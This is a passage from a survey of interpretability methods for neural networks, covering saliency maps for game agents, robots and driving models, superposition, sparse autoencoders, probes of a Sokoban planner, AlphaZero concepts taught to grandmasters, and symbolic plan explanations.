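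However, someone has to decide in advance that the ball, the paddle and the bricks are the objects worth counting, and label their pixels in every frame. With the other kinds of saliency map that Beylier and colleagues tried on their custom Pong, more than 60% of the saliency fell on the background, outside every labelled object. They also acknowledge that distances and speeds are hard to label. This is a serious omission in Pong, where a good move depends on how high the ball is relative to the paddle. Two agents could have the same share of saliency on the ball and the paddle even if one moved towards the ball and the other moved away.

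An object's size also affects its share of the saliency. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball, its share was larger even before training began. Because of this bias, a 60% share for the bricks is weak evidence by itself of how much an agent relies on them. Comparing agents on identical frames largely removes the bias.

### Why this move rather than that one

Another improvement is to make the map show what affects the specific choice being explained. Suppose a chess program estimates the value of three possible moves as 5, 4 and 1, and plays the first. Removing a distant pawn lowers all three estimates by 2, because the position is now worse whichever move the program plays. Removing a bishop lowers only the first estimate by 2, because the bishop protects the piece that is about to move.

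| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual position | 5 | 4 | 1 | Move 1 |
| Without the pawn | 3 | 2 | −1 | Move 1 |
| Without the bishop | 3 | 4 | 1 | Move 2 |

A map that adds up the squared changes in all the outputs, as perturbation saliency does, gives the pawn three times as much importance as the bishop. A map of the chosen move's estimate alone gives them the same importance, since each removal lowers it by 2. Neither map singles out the bishop, although only the bishop affects the choice. What does is the change in the gap between the chosen move a and an alternative b:

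C = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] − [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, b)]

where s′ is the position without the piece. For moves 1 and 2, this gives 0 for the pawn and 2 for the bishop. The formula requires someone to name the alternative, which is exactly what most saliency maps leave vague.

Puri and colleagues addressed this problem in *Explain Your Move* (2020), using chess among their examples, with the subtitle phrase "specific and relevant feature attribution" describing their approach. Saulières lists it among the methods that alter the input and measure the effect on Q. Other methods compute a gradient map for one chosen action, so they separate the actions without comparing them.

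Saulières found five works that generate a situation in which the agent would have acted differently, which even a good contrastive score doesn't show. In an example from Ms Pacman, the agent moves right, and the question is what would have made it move left. An earlier method produced a frame without Ms Pacman, which explains nothing. A later one placed Ms Pacman safely in the left part of the maze. A viewer can form a hypothesis from the second frame, but still has to work out which of its differences from the original mattered.

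### Robots that follow instructions

For a robot, the effects of an altered input also build up over time. If we blur the camera for a second, the arm moves slightly differently, which changes the camera's next image. The error may then grow, or the robot may correct it. Most saliency methods measure only how much the next action changes.

Kim and Park (2026) tested whether this is good enough in *IMPACT-VLA*. They studied a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements. For each of 30 simulated tasks, they divided one successful run into three to six phases. They then replaced one or more inputs during chosen phases, for example the wrist camera during the first phase, and ran the task again to the end. They measured the importance of each input in each phase by its Shapley value for success,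 estimated from 128 random orders.

To check the resulting rankings, they replaced the one to five most important inputs and measured how much of the original success disappeared. Their method scored 0.810 (higher is better), compared with 0.670 for a ranking based on the immediate change in the action and 0.278 for a random one. A much simpler method, which replaces one input at a time and also runs the task to the end, scored 0.780. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from running the task to the end rather than from the Shapley values.

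The most important input changed between phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In one set of tasks, the written instruction mattered most near the start, and the wrist camera and joint positions mattered more later. Inputs could also substitute for one another across time, which a map of a single moment can't show. Among pairs of inputs that seemed to overlap in this way, the later one added an average of 2.5 percentage points to the success rate when the earlier one was intact, but 8.2 points when it was missing.

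Kim and Park's method scores whole inputs, such as a camera, rather than parts of an image. They tested it on only one model, in simulation, and defined the phases of each task from a single successful run. But the method measures whether the robot completes the task, which is what its user cares about.

In *GRAF-VLA*, Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) ran a similar test on saliency maps of images. Their method scores each image patch by combining gradients with attention weights. They compared it with AGVP, a simpler method that averages only the attention weights. At every step, they masked the highest-scoring 10% of patches and let the robot continue with the rest. The table shows how often it still completed the task.

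| Patches masked | Meta-World (50 tasks) | LIBERO (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Highest in AGVP, early layers | 35.4% | 41.5% |
| Highest in AGVP, all layers | 43.6% | 54.2% |
| Highest in GRAF-VLA | 18.8% | 59.5% |

All the maps identified patches that the robot needed much more than it needed random ones. GRAF-VLA was clearly better on Meta-World but not on LIBERO, where the robot has two cameras and may be able to use one when a patch is missing from the other. The researchers had tuned GRAF-VLA's settings with this kind of test but left AGVP at its published settings, so part of the lead may come from tuning.

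On Meta-World, Agrawal and colleagues also measured the immediate effect on the robot's planned movements. AGVP did slightly better on this measure, where masking 40% of the patches changed the plan by 19.0 units with AGVP and 18.1 with GRAF-VLA. So GRAF-VLA altered the next movements less but did more damage to the whole task, which fits Kim and Park's finding.

A person could still misread these maps, which highlight corners of the image that have nothing to do with the task. Agrawal and colleagues explain that networks of this type store information about the whole scene in patches where little is happening. The network may therefore be using the corner patches for this stored information rather than for what the corner of the scene shows. As with Grad-CAM, a bright patch doesn't always show which part of the picture the network is using.

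Attribution for robots can also cover the instruction. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) studies networks that follow directions through a building or a similar space. One of its measures records how the planned actions change when words in the instruction are deleted or replaced with their antonyms. Like moving a tunnel in Breakout, replacing "left" with "right" produces an input that could really occur, and it changes the meaning instead of just removing information.

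Some papers don't run such tests. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) supports its design qualitatively with maps of a robot policy that are bright over the object and the gripper. These maps are reassuring, but a map of a poor policy might be bright in the same places.

### Driving

*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) argues that saliency maps are of limited use for self-driving systems because they highlight only the most prominent factor, while these systems must consider many at once. *TuringPAI* (2026) compares two versions of a driving model using saliency maps for a planned route across seven cameras. One version's maps show some attribution around a road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, at the front left that is less apparent in the other's. The paper is appropriately cautious, saying only that this may indicate an additional cue.

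Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested a driving model directly. Its input is a list of nearby objects, so they could remove one car or pedestrian at a time without leaving a hole in an image. They did this in more than 80,000 simulated scenes and defined the relevance of an object as

R = max(change in planned speed / 2 m/s, average shift of planned path / 1.5 m)

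An object counts as relevant if R is above 1. The thresholds are high because listing the same objects in a different order could change the plan by nearly that much.

They then checked whether the model's attention weights identified the same objects. None of the three ways of combining the weights found every relevant object. A looser cut-off found more of them but also included many objects that made little or no difference, while a stricter one missed more relevant objects. The weights from the last layer, which researchers often use, did worst. Attention worked well on straight roads with one lane each way, but less well on multi-lane roads and at junctions, where a driver would have more to explain.

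The standard of comparison also has a weakness. If two slow cars are ahead, one behind the other, removing either may barely change the planned speed, so both would count as irrelevant. This is the same problem as with the "either" detector. Some of the objects that attention seemed to flag wrongly may have been backups of this kind, but Lusvarghi and Gozalvez don't report how many.

Attributions may be useful in driving even if nobody looks at them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, computed maps for three driving systems with six cameras each. They reduced each map to three numbers that measure how concentrated it is over all the images together, within each image, and between cameras. They suspected that a plan is more likely to be bad if it depends on very little of the camera images.

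From these three numbers, they could predict whether a planned route would hit something with an AUROC of about 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. Predictions from the number and arrangement of objects in the scene reached only 0.55 to 0.64, so the maps added information about the system beyond how crowded the road was. The three numbers correlated more weakly with the size of the error in the planned route, at about 0.30.

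A warning light of this kind doesn't need to explain anything, and it avoids the errors people make when they interpret the pictures. But Yang and colleagues used recorded drives, in which the car never follows the plan and other drivers never react to it. Only a test with the system in control could show whether the warning would come early enough to prevent a collision.

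## Why learned encodings are hard to explain, and what has been read from them

A saliency map links a network's output to its input and leaves out everything in between. For the Pong agent, it leaves out the 256 activations, which have no labels and are hard to label well.

### One property, many units

Suppose a Pong agent needs the height h and the speed s of the ball. One network might have a separate unit for each. Another might have the units

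u₁ = h + s and u₂ = h − s

Both networks hold the same information, because the next layer can recover the height as (u₁ + u₂)/2 and the speed as (u₁ − u₂)/2. But u₁ rises both when the ball climbs and when it speeds up, so neither "height" nor "speed" alone describes it, and switching it off disturbs both quantities. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The two networks can produce identical outputs, so training to reduce error doesn't favor the readable one.

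In real networks, a single prediction can depend on very many units. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured this in 23 open language models. For each word or piece of a word, the test kept only the most active hidden units and set the others to zero, allowing the model's prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its units and the largest needed 21.5%. The share falls with size, but the largest model has so many more units that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if every unit had a clear label, an explanation that listed them all would be too long for anyone to read.

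### More features than units

In the Pong example, two quantities share two units, and a little algebra separates them. This no longer works in general if a network stores more features than it has units, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. Three features can share two units if their directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane:

wheel = (1, 0), ear = (−0.5, 0.87), leaf = (−0.5, −0.87)

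A picture's encoding is the sum of its features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. To read a feature back, we multiply the encoding by the feature's direction, number by number, and add up the products.

| Features in the picture | Encoding | Readings for wheel, ear, leaf | With negatives set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Wheel and ear | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
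| Wheel and a faint ear (0.4) | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| Wheel, ear and leaf | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If we discard the negative readings, we recover a wheel by itself exactly. With a wheel and an ear, the readings still show which two features are present, but not how strong each one is. But if the ear is faint and the wheel is clear, the ear disappears from the readings. A picture with all three features has the same encoding as a picture with none.

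*A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains that a network can avoid losing performance if its features are rarely active. If each of these three features appears in 5% of pictures, independently of the others, two or more appear together in fewer than 1% of pictures. If each appears in half of the pictures, two or more appear together in half of them.

The units are hard to label. A wheel, an ear and a leaf set the first unit to 1, −0.5 and −0.5 respectively, so it responds to all three. By contrast, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* quotes an ideal in which each unit of a classifier responds to one visual feature, such as a dog's snout.

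A map over pixels can't show this structure. For a picture that contains only a wheel, and nothing close to an ear or a leaf, the network above and one with a separate unit for each feature both give "wheel" a score of 1, and their gradient maps are the same. If we add an ear, the score stays at 1 in the network with separate units but drops to 0.5 in the other. Nobody could have predicted this drop from the first picture's map. It happens because of the angle between the network's directions for "wheel" and "ear". A map of the new picture would show that the ear affects the score for "wheel", but not the angle, so a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network has learned that wheels and ears don't belong together.

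Researchers now disagree about how much superposition real image networks contain. The best-known evidence for it was a unit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this unit. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata attributes the confusing units in the network's last layer to flaws in the architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata finds 99% to 100% of that layer's units easy to interpret.

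If this holds up, superposition is a smaller obstacle in image networks than most researchers had assumed. Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, and Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that Cammarata's company, Goodfire, can automatically generate descriptions that predict when a language model's units will fire. testingthewaters adds that researchers studied these units largely to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that fits ordinary inputs may not fit those situations, so it also matters how people test the descriptions.

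### Patterns that people can't see

A unit can also respond to something that people have no word for because they can't see it. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 1 or −1. Changing one pixel from black to white changes the sum by 1. Now suppose every pixel changes by only 0.004, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary image file and too small for a person to see. If the pixels with a weight of 1 get brighter and those with a weight of −1 get darker, the sum rises by 40.

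Researchers call such patterns non-robust features if they help to predict the right label but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people, and they cite a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, among others. In that study, the researchers altered photographs in ways that people could not see but that made a trained network give the wrong answer. They then labelled the altered photographs with those wrong answers and trained a new network on them. The new network did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, even though its training labels looked wrong to people, so the faint patterns must be real evidence for the labels.

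This makes saliency maps easy to misread. If the pattern lies across a dog's fur, a faithful map is bright over the dog, and the viewer assumes the network is responding to fur, ears or a snout. The pattern may also appear in the map as grain, which SmoothGrad removes to make the map clearer.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Some encodings may be hard to explain because they are disorganised. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw practically the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The activations of any hidden unit also form a picture, which makes these networks unusually easy to inspect.

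One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors looked at 15 pictures and chose the parents of the next generation, and the software made random changes to the networks that generated those parents. Visitors didn't have to aim for a particular picture. Kumar and colleagues gave the other network the same layout but random initial weights, then trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull.

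In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units form an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing one weight in the bred network may make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture in ways with no obvious meaning.

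Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's encoding fractured, because it handles the two halves of the skull separately, and entangled, because things that should vary independently affect each other. They suspect that large models have the same problem. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials. But in all three trials with animals, it answered that three chickens, two ducks and four geese make ten. These errors are consistent with that suspicion, but wrong answers alone can't show how a network encodes numbers.

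The trained network might still be tidy in the right combinations of units, as with u₁ and u₂, so Kumar and colleagues tried other combinations. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how anyone labels the units. The trained network's skull still fell apart, while the bred network's skull changed in meaningful ways.

Since the two networks give almost the same output for every input, a method that only compares inputs with outputs can't distinguish them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two encodings can match on all observed data and still differ when someone intervenes.

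The bred skull may be an unfair standard, because people chose its ancestors by eye and may have favoured networks whose changes made visual sense. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) used an AI model to choose instead. The resulting skull mostly stayed intact when its weights were changed, but no single weight controlled a feature such as the mouth or the eyes. It was a different skull, and evolution had also shaped the network's layout, so the comparison with gradient descent doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

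Other follow-ups suggest that gradient descent can do better under the right conditions. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, repeatedly removed units that duplicated others and retrained the rest, shrinking one network from 5,477 weights to 343. They then changed each weight in turn and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. Some changes passed this test, whereas none did in networks shrunk by three standard methods. The result also depended on the number of layers, and the best number differed for each picture.

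In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a small second network to compress the main network's activations, and penalised the main network during training for activations that didn't compress well. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular units. The method also helped a network learn division modulo 97, where arithmetic wraps around at 97. Networks usually memorise the training examples for this task long before they can solve new ones. The typical run took 98,000 steps to solve new examples with a standard method, and 8,000 when the researchers added the best version of the penalty. Regular encodings may therefore help networks learn as well as make them easier for people to interpret, although these are small networks on narrow tasks.

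### Looking for a concept that people already have

None of this stops researchers from looking for a particular concept in the activations. A concept activation vector, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a direction that stands for something like "striped". To find it, collect pictures with stripes and pictures without, and record the activations that each sets off in one layer. Then fit a simple linear classifier that separates the two groups. The concept's vector v points straight from the side without stripes to the side with them, so it doesn't matter how many units share the concept. The sensitivity of a class score S to the concept is

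sensitivity = ∇S(a) · v

where a is the picture's list of activations in that layer. It measures how fast the score for "zebra", say, would rise if the encoding became slightly more "striped". Researchers usually report the proportion of zebra pictures for which it is positive.

The variable is now a word that people understand, which clearly improves on pixels. But someone has to think of the concept first, and its examples may have something else in common, such as grass in the background. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) mentions a finding that different sets of examples can lead to inconsistent conclusions about the same network.

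A concept vector describes what matters but not where it is in the picture. Concept relevance propagation addresses both. It starts like layer-wise relevance propagation, but at a chosen layer it keeps only the relevance of one unit, or of a group of units that stands for a concept, and sets the rest to zero before continuing down to the pixels. If a score of 10 reaches three units as 6, 3 and 1, the method can draw a separate map for each share. Beside each map it shows pictures, or pieces of pictures, in which that unit was especially relevant.

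This addresses the problem people had with the foxes, where an ordinary map highlighted an ear without showing what about the ear mattered. If the example pictures all have black-tipped ears, a viewer can guess that the tip's colour matters. The guess still needs testing, and if the unit responds to several unrelated things, the examples will be mixed.

### Learning the vocabulary from the network

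A sparse autoencoder looks for features without a list of concepts. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical one. An image network turns each patch of a photograph into a list x of 768 activations. The autoencoder expands this into a list z of 8,192 features and then tries to rebuild the original:

z = max(0, W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The weights W and constants b come from training, which reduces

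average squared difference between x̂ and x + 0.01 × average size of the features in z

The last term keeps most features at or near zero, so that a few describe each patch. The wheel example is a small version of this, with two activations in and three features out. After training, researchers name a feature by looking at the patches that activate it most strongly, then test the name by changing the feature.

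The rebuilt activations are not perfect copies. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports the remaining error for several networks. With 8,192 features and 32 allowed at a time, the error was 0.39 for DINOv2-base, a widely used image network, and 0.19 for one of the text networks. Allowing 128 features at a time reduced the errors to 0.30 and 0.13. The part of the activations missing from the copies also affects the network's output, and the named features don't explain that part.

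Adding features reduces the error, but *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) notes that as the number of features grows without limit, every example eventually gets its own feature. Those features would explain as little as Buijsman's table of a network's output for every input.

Sparse autoencoders also have trouble beating simpler tools. *Position* (2025), which defends them, accepts that they do worse than other methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. It argues that their strength is discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. But even then, the usual summary scores often can't distinguish features that a network has learned from artefacts that also appear when its weights are random. Saliency maps had the same problem when researchers scrambled the weights.

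Circuit tracing tries to show how features combine to produce an output. It uses transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder takes the input to one part of a network and learns to reproduce that part's output through sparse features. For a given picture, researchers calculate how much each active feature adds to features in later layers, and remove the weak connections. The remaining connections form a graph from the picture to the answer. Researchers then suppress some of the features in the original network and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. This check is essential because the graph describes the transcoders, which may compute that output differently from the network.

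Researchers developed these methods mainly on language models and have only recently applied them to images. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tests whether transcoders can replace the activations of an image network. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends circuit tracing to models that take images and text, and reports finding no earlier use of transcoders on such models. It is too early to say how many of an image classifier's decisions can be traced this way.

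### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. An agent that plays well might be planning ahead. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the activations of an agent that had learned from rewards alone, without a built-in simulator of the game. They decided against saliency maps because the results can depend on subjective interpretation.

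The agent's network has 32 activations for each square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict from these activations the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The probes did far better than similar ones that received the board itself, so the network must have done most of the computation. When the predictions were drawn as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predicted routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before its first move.

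A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, in which the agent normally takes the short one. Each answer that a probe can give has its own vector w, and adding it to the activations g of a square,

g′ = g + w

pushes the encoding towards that answer. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for a suitable direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

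| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the gap is less certain for boxes in the first layer. In the last layer, the gap is very large for both kinds of route.

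Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read a closely related agent's plan without probes. The network's 96 channels are grids of activations with one value per square. In a channel for "box moves right", a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. They identified 59 channels that hold parts of the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

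They also worked out much of how the network builds a plan. Some filters start short paths at the boxes and targets, and others extend each path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along the path. This erases the last few steps and lets another route take over.

This account led to a prediction about unfamiliar boards. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and its long paths tended to fade on much larger ones. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending filters by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. One level is a small test, but few explanations of neural networks have passed a similar one. The researchers couldn't find a meaning for 21 of the 96 channels.

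### Chess ideas taught to grandmasters

The Sokoban researchers knew what they were looking for. Schut and colleagues wanted to find ideas that people don't yet have, in AlphaZero, a chess program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. They couldn't start from labelled examples of an unknown idea, so they used the program's own choices. When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares many possible continuations. For each concept, Schut and colleagues took a continuation that it preferred and others that it rejected, and looked for the vector v with the smallest total size such that

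v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations along the preferred and rejected lines. Keeping v small makes most of its entries zero, which helps to leave out anything irrelevant.

The researchers tried to teach each concept vector to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, using positions that illustrated it, and 97.6% of the concepts failed their criteria. They discarded 27.1% of the rest because those vectors did not distinguish AlphaZero's games from human ones well enough.

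Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and went on to new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so this was also a test of whether people could predict the program. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
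|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and the later puzzles may have been easier. No grandmaster practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions for comparison. The researchers did run such a comparison with the weaker program, which improved more after practising on a concept's own positions than on random ones.

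One of the concepts combines improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one example, White moves a bishop forward only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it. The pawn move weakens the black king, which makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before a lesson on it, and two of four new ones afterwards. For another concept, using extra space while behind in material, a grandmaster solved a puzzle before the lesson but missed one afterwards.

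The grandmasters learned from examples, without being given a rule, and could partly apply what they had learned to new positions. Neither they nor Schut and colleagues could fully put it into words, though the researchers found links to familiar ideas such as space and recapturing pieces.

### How deep these readings go

The Sokoban work does best on the checklist for depth. Its variables are directions of movement, which are abstract enough to apply to any level but specific enough to leave out the colour of the walls. The experiments include both changes inside the network and new boards. The work also provides a clear contrast, because it explains why the agent takes the long route rather than the short one. Its accuracy is uneven, since changing the channels for box movement produced the intended alternative action 86.3% of the time, but changing those for agent movement did so only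 53.2% of the time, partly because those channels don't matter while the agent is pushing a box.

The AlphaZero concepts have suitably abstract variables and a contrast between preferred and rejected lines. Their range is harder to judge because nobody can state exactly when a concept applies. Sparse features of images are even weaker explanations. A name such as "aircraft wing" identifies a variable, but researchers have to change the feature to find out how much the output would change without it and which label would replace the current one. The part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild limits how accurate these findings can be.

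### Whether people can understand every learned algorithm

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "explanatory optimism" for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new data. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true. The conjecture doesn't cover everything in a network, and they accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

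The Sokoban agent supports the conjecture, because its planning method resembles one that programmers already use. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* takes a similar view of the wider field. It acknowledges that some researchers have given up on complete understanding to pursue more practical goals, but points to progress in finding simpler circuits that still match the network.

The size of neural networks is one reason to doubt how fully researchers can explain them. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Another reason is that understanding the parts may not explain the whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare explanations of single units to particle physics, from which nobody can simply derive biology. Someone could know what every unit does and still be unable to usefully explain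 why a model gives bad advice.

An encoding that nobody can explain may be a good encoding in unfamiliar terms, or it may be a jumble. Sheppard and colleagues point out that researchers have no reliable way to tell which, and tend to blame their tools. The tools are partly to blame. A sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once, so it will misdescribe a network for which that isn't true. But if researchers can blame the tools for every failure, no experiment will ever provide evidence against the conjecture.

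The successes so far come from favourable cases. Sokoban has simple rules and a grid that the network's layout matches, and Bush and colleagues could guess in advance what a plan would have to contain. Nobody can list in advance what a network must represent to separate kit foxes from red foxes. People can sometimes learn concepts that nobody had listed, as four of the world's best players did with AlphaZero's, but even they missed more than half of the puzzles.

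## Explaining decisions in shared symbols

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts got better at predicting its moves, but they couldn't fully put into words what they had learned. A concept is hard to pass on or dispute when people can't fully put it into words, which is one reason to want explanations in shared symbols, as Kambhampati and colleagues do.

One alternative to shared symbols is for people to learn to read the system's own encodings, but this puts the whole burden on the people the system is meant to serve. Another is for both sides to exchange raw data, such as highlighted image regions and recordings of movements. Raw data works well enough for a skill that nobody can describe. But someone who wants a kitchen robot never to carry a knife past a child can say so in one sentence. If they could only pick the better of two recordings, they might need dozens of pairs,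 and the robot could still conclude that the problem was its speed.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved language to escape this kind of load. They don't measure the load, so the claim rests on its plausibility and on results like the failure of saliency maps to help people with the foxes. They also describe their system EXPAND, in which symbols save work when a person conveys information to an agent. The person names the objects that matter for an action, and an object detector converts the names into image regions for training the agent.

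Researchers can add a symbolic explanation afterwards, at the risk of misstating what the network does, or they can build a system that chooses its actions in symbols.

### "Why not just walk left?"

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that adds the explanation afterwards, showing users why the system chose its plan rather than theirs. The main example comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The system's plan is to climb down to the floor, jump over a skull and go on to a key, at a total cost of 20. A user asks why the character doesn't just walk left instead of jumping.

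Users first have to supply a vocabulary by naming concepts that seem relevant, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left". A classifier for each concept learns from examples to detect it in new game states. The system also needs a simulator where it can try out actions.

The system runs the user's plan in the simulator until a step fails, which here is walking left into the skull. It then looks for a missing precondition, a concept that must be present for the action to work but is absent at that moment. Every absent concept is a candidate. To narrow them down, the system makes random moves from states along the two plans and collects states in which walking left works. A concept that is absent from any of these can't be a precondition. With an invented vocabulary of three concepts, the search might go like this:

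| State | Holding the key | On the top platform | No skull on the left | Walking left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's plan | No | No | No | Fails |
| Sample 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Works |
| Sample 2 | No | No | Yes | Works |

The first sample eliminates the key and the second eliminates the platform. The system's explanation is that walking left failed because there was a skull on the left. If the samples had eliminated every candidate, the system would have reported that the vocabulary lacked a necessary concept.

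Some alternatives work but cost too much. The researchers added an "attack" action to the game, and a user might ask why the character doesn't attack the skull. The system looks for the lowest cost of attacking among the sampled states with a skull on the left. It answers that attacking there costs at least 500, more than the whole original plan.

Each answer comes with a confidence. Suppose a concept has even odds of being a precondition and is present in a proportion p of all states. If it is also present in all n sampled states where the action works, and the classifier makes no errors, then

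confidence = 1 / (1 + pⁿ)

If a concept holds in half of all states, five samples are enough for 97% confidence. If it holds in 99.9% of states, 100 samples raise confidence to only 52%, because the concept would probably have been present anyway.

The researchers tested four failing alternatives in Montezuma's Revenge, with 20 concepts per screen, and several in variants of the box-pushing game Sokoban. The method found the right precondition or cost every time, but its confidence was barely above 50% for the three alternatives on the first screen, compared with 86% for the fourth and over 99% for the Sokoban costs. "No skull on the left" is true almost everywhere, so its presence is weak evidence. The method chose it because the samples had ruled out the other candidates, which a user who saw only the percentage wouldn't know.

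Sreedharan and colleagues also compared these explanations with saliency maps. People played a Sokoban variant in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push the box. When a move failed, 23 participants saw the missing precondition and 25 saw a map that highlighted an area including the switch. Those who saw the precondition solved the puzzle in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who saw the map (p = 0.021). The result is clear but unsurprising, since the missing precondition is practically the solution. People could use the rule to play, but the result doesn't show whether they could predict an agent.

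The method's explanations describe the game, not whatever chose the plan. In these experiments, the researchers produced the plans themselves by playing. If the same kind of system were asked why a Pong agent moved up instead of staying still, it might correctly answer that the ball would otherwise have got past. That would explain why moving up was a good move without revealing that the agent was following its opponent's paddle.

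### Agents that choose in symbols

Researchers can avoid this gap by building the agent so that it decides in symbols. Saulières lists 88 works that produce a readable policy. In 54 of them the agent learns the readable policy directly, and in the other 34 a readable copy imitates an existing policy. Decision trees are the most common form, used in 27 works, and only eight use programs.

A related design, the concept bottleneck, keeps a neural network but forces its information through a layer of named concepts:

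c = g(x) and y = f(c)

Here x is the image, c is a list of concepts such as "red" or "has wings", and y is the output. The second part, f, receives only the concepts.

The tree-based Pong agent that exposed the shortcut has two such layers. The first lists the objects in the frame with their positions and other properties. The second applies fixed formulas to these properties to calculate values such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to play from these values, and Delfosse and colleagues then convert it into a decision tree that chooses the moves. At one moment in Skiing, the tree steers right because the player is more than 15 pixels from the left flag horizontally.

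The trees rely heavily on the ready-made relations because each branch compares just one number with a fixed threshold. Without a "distance" variable, even checking whether the paddle is below the ball takes a long series of tests. When the researchers removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games, while neural networks given the same objects did clearly worse in only one.

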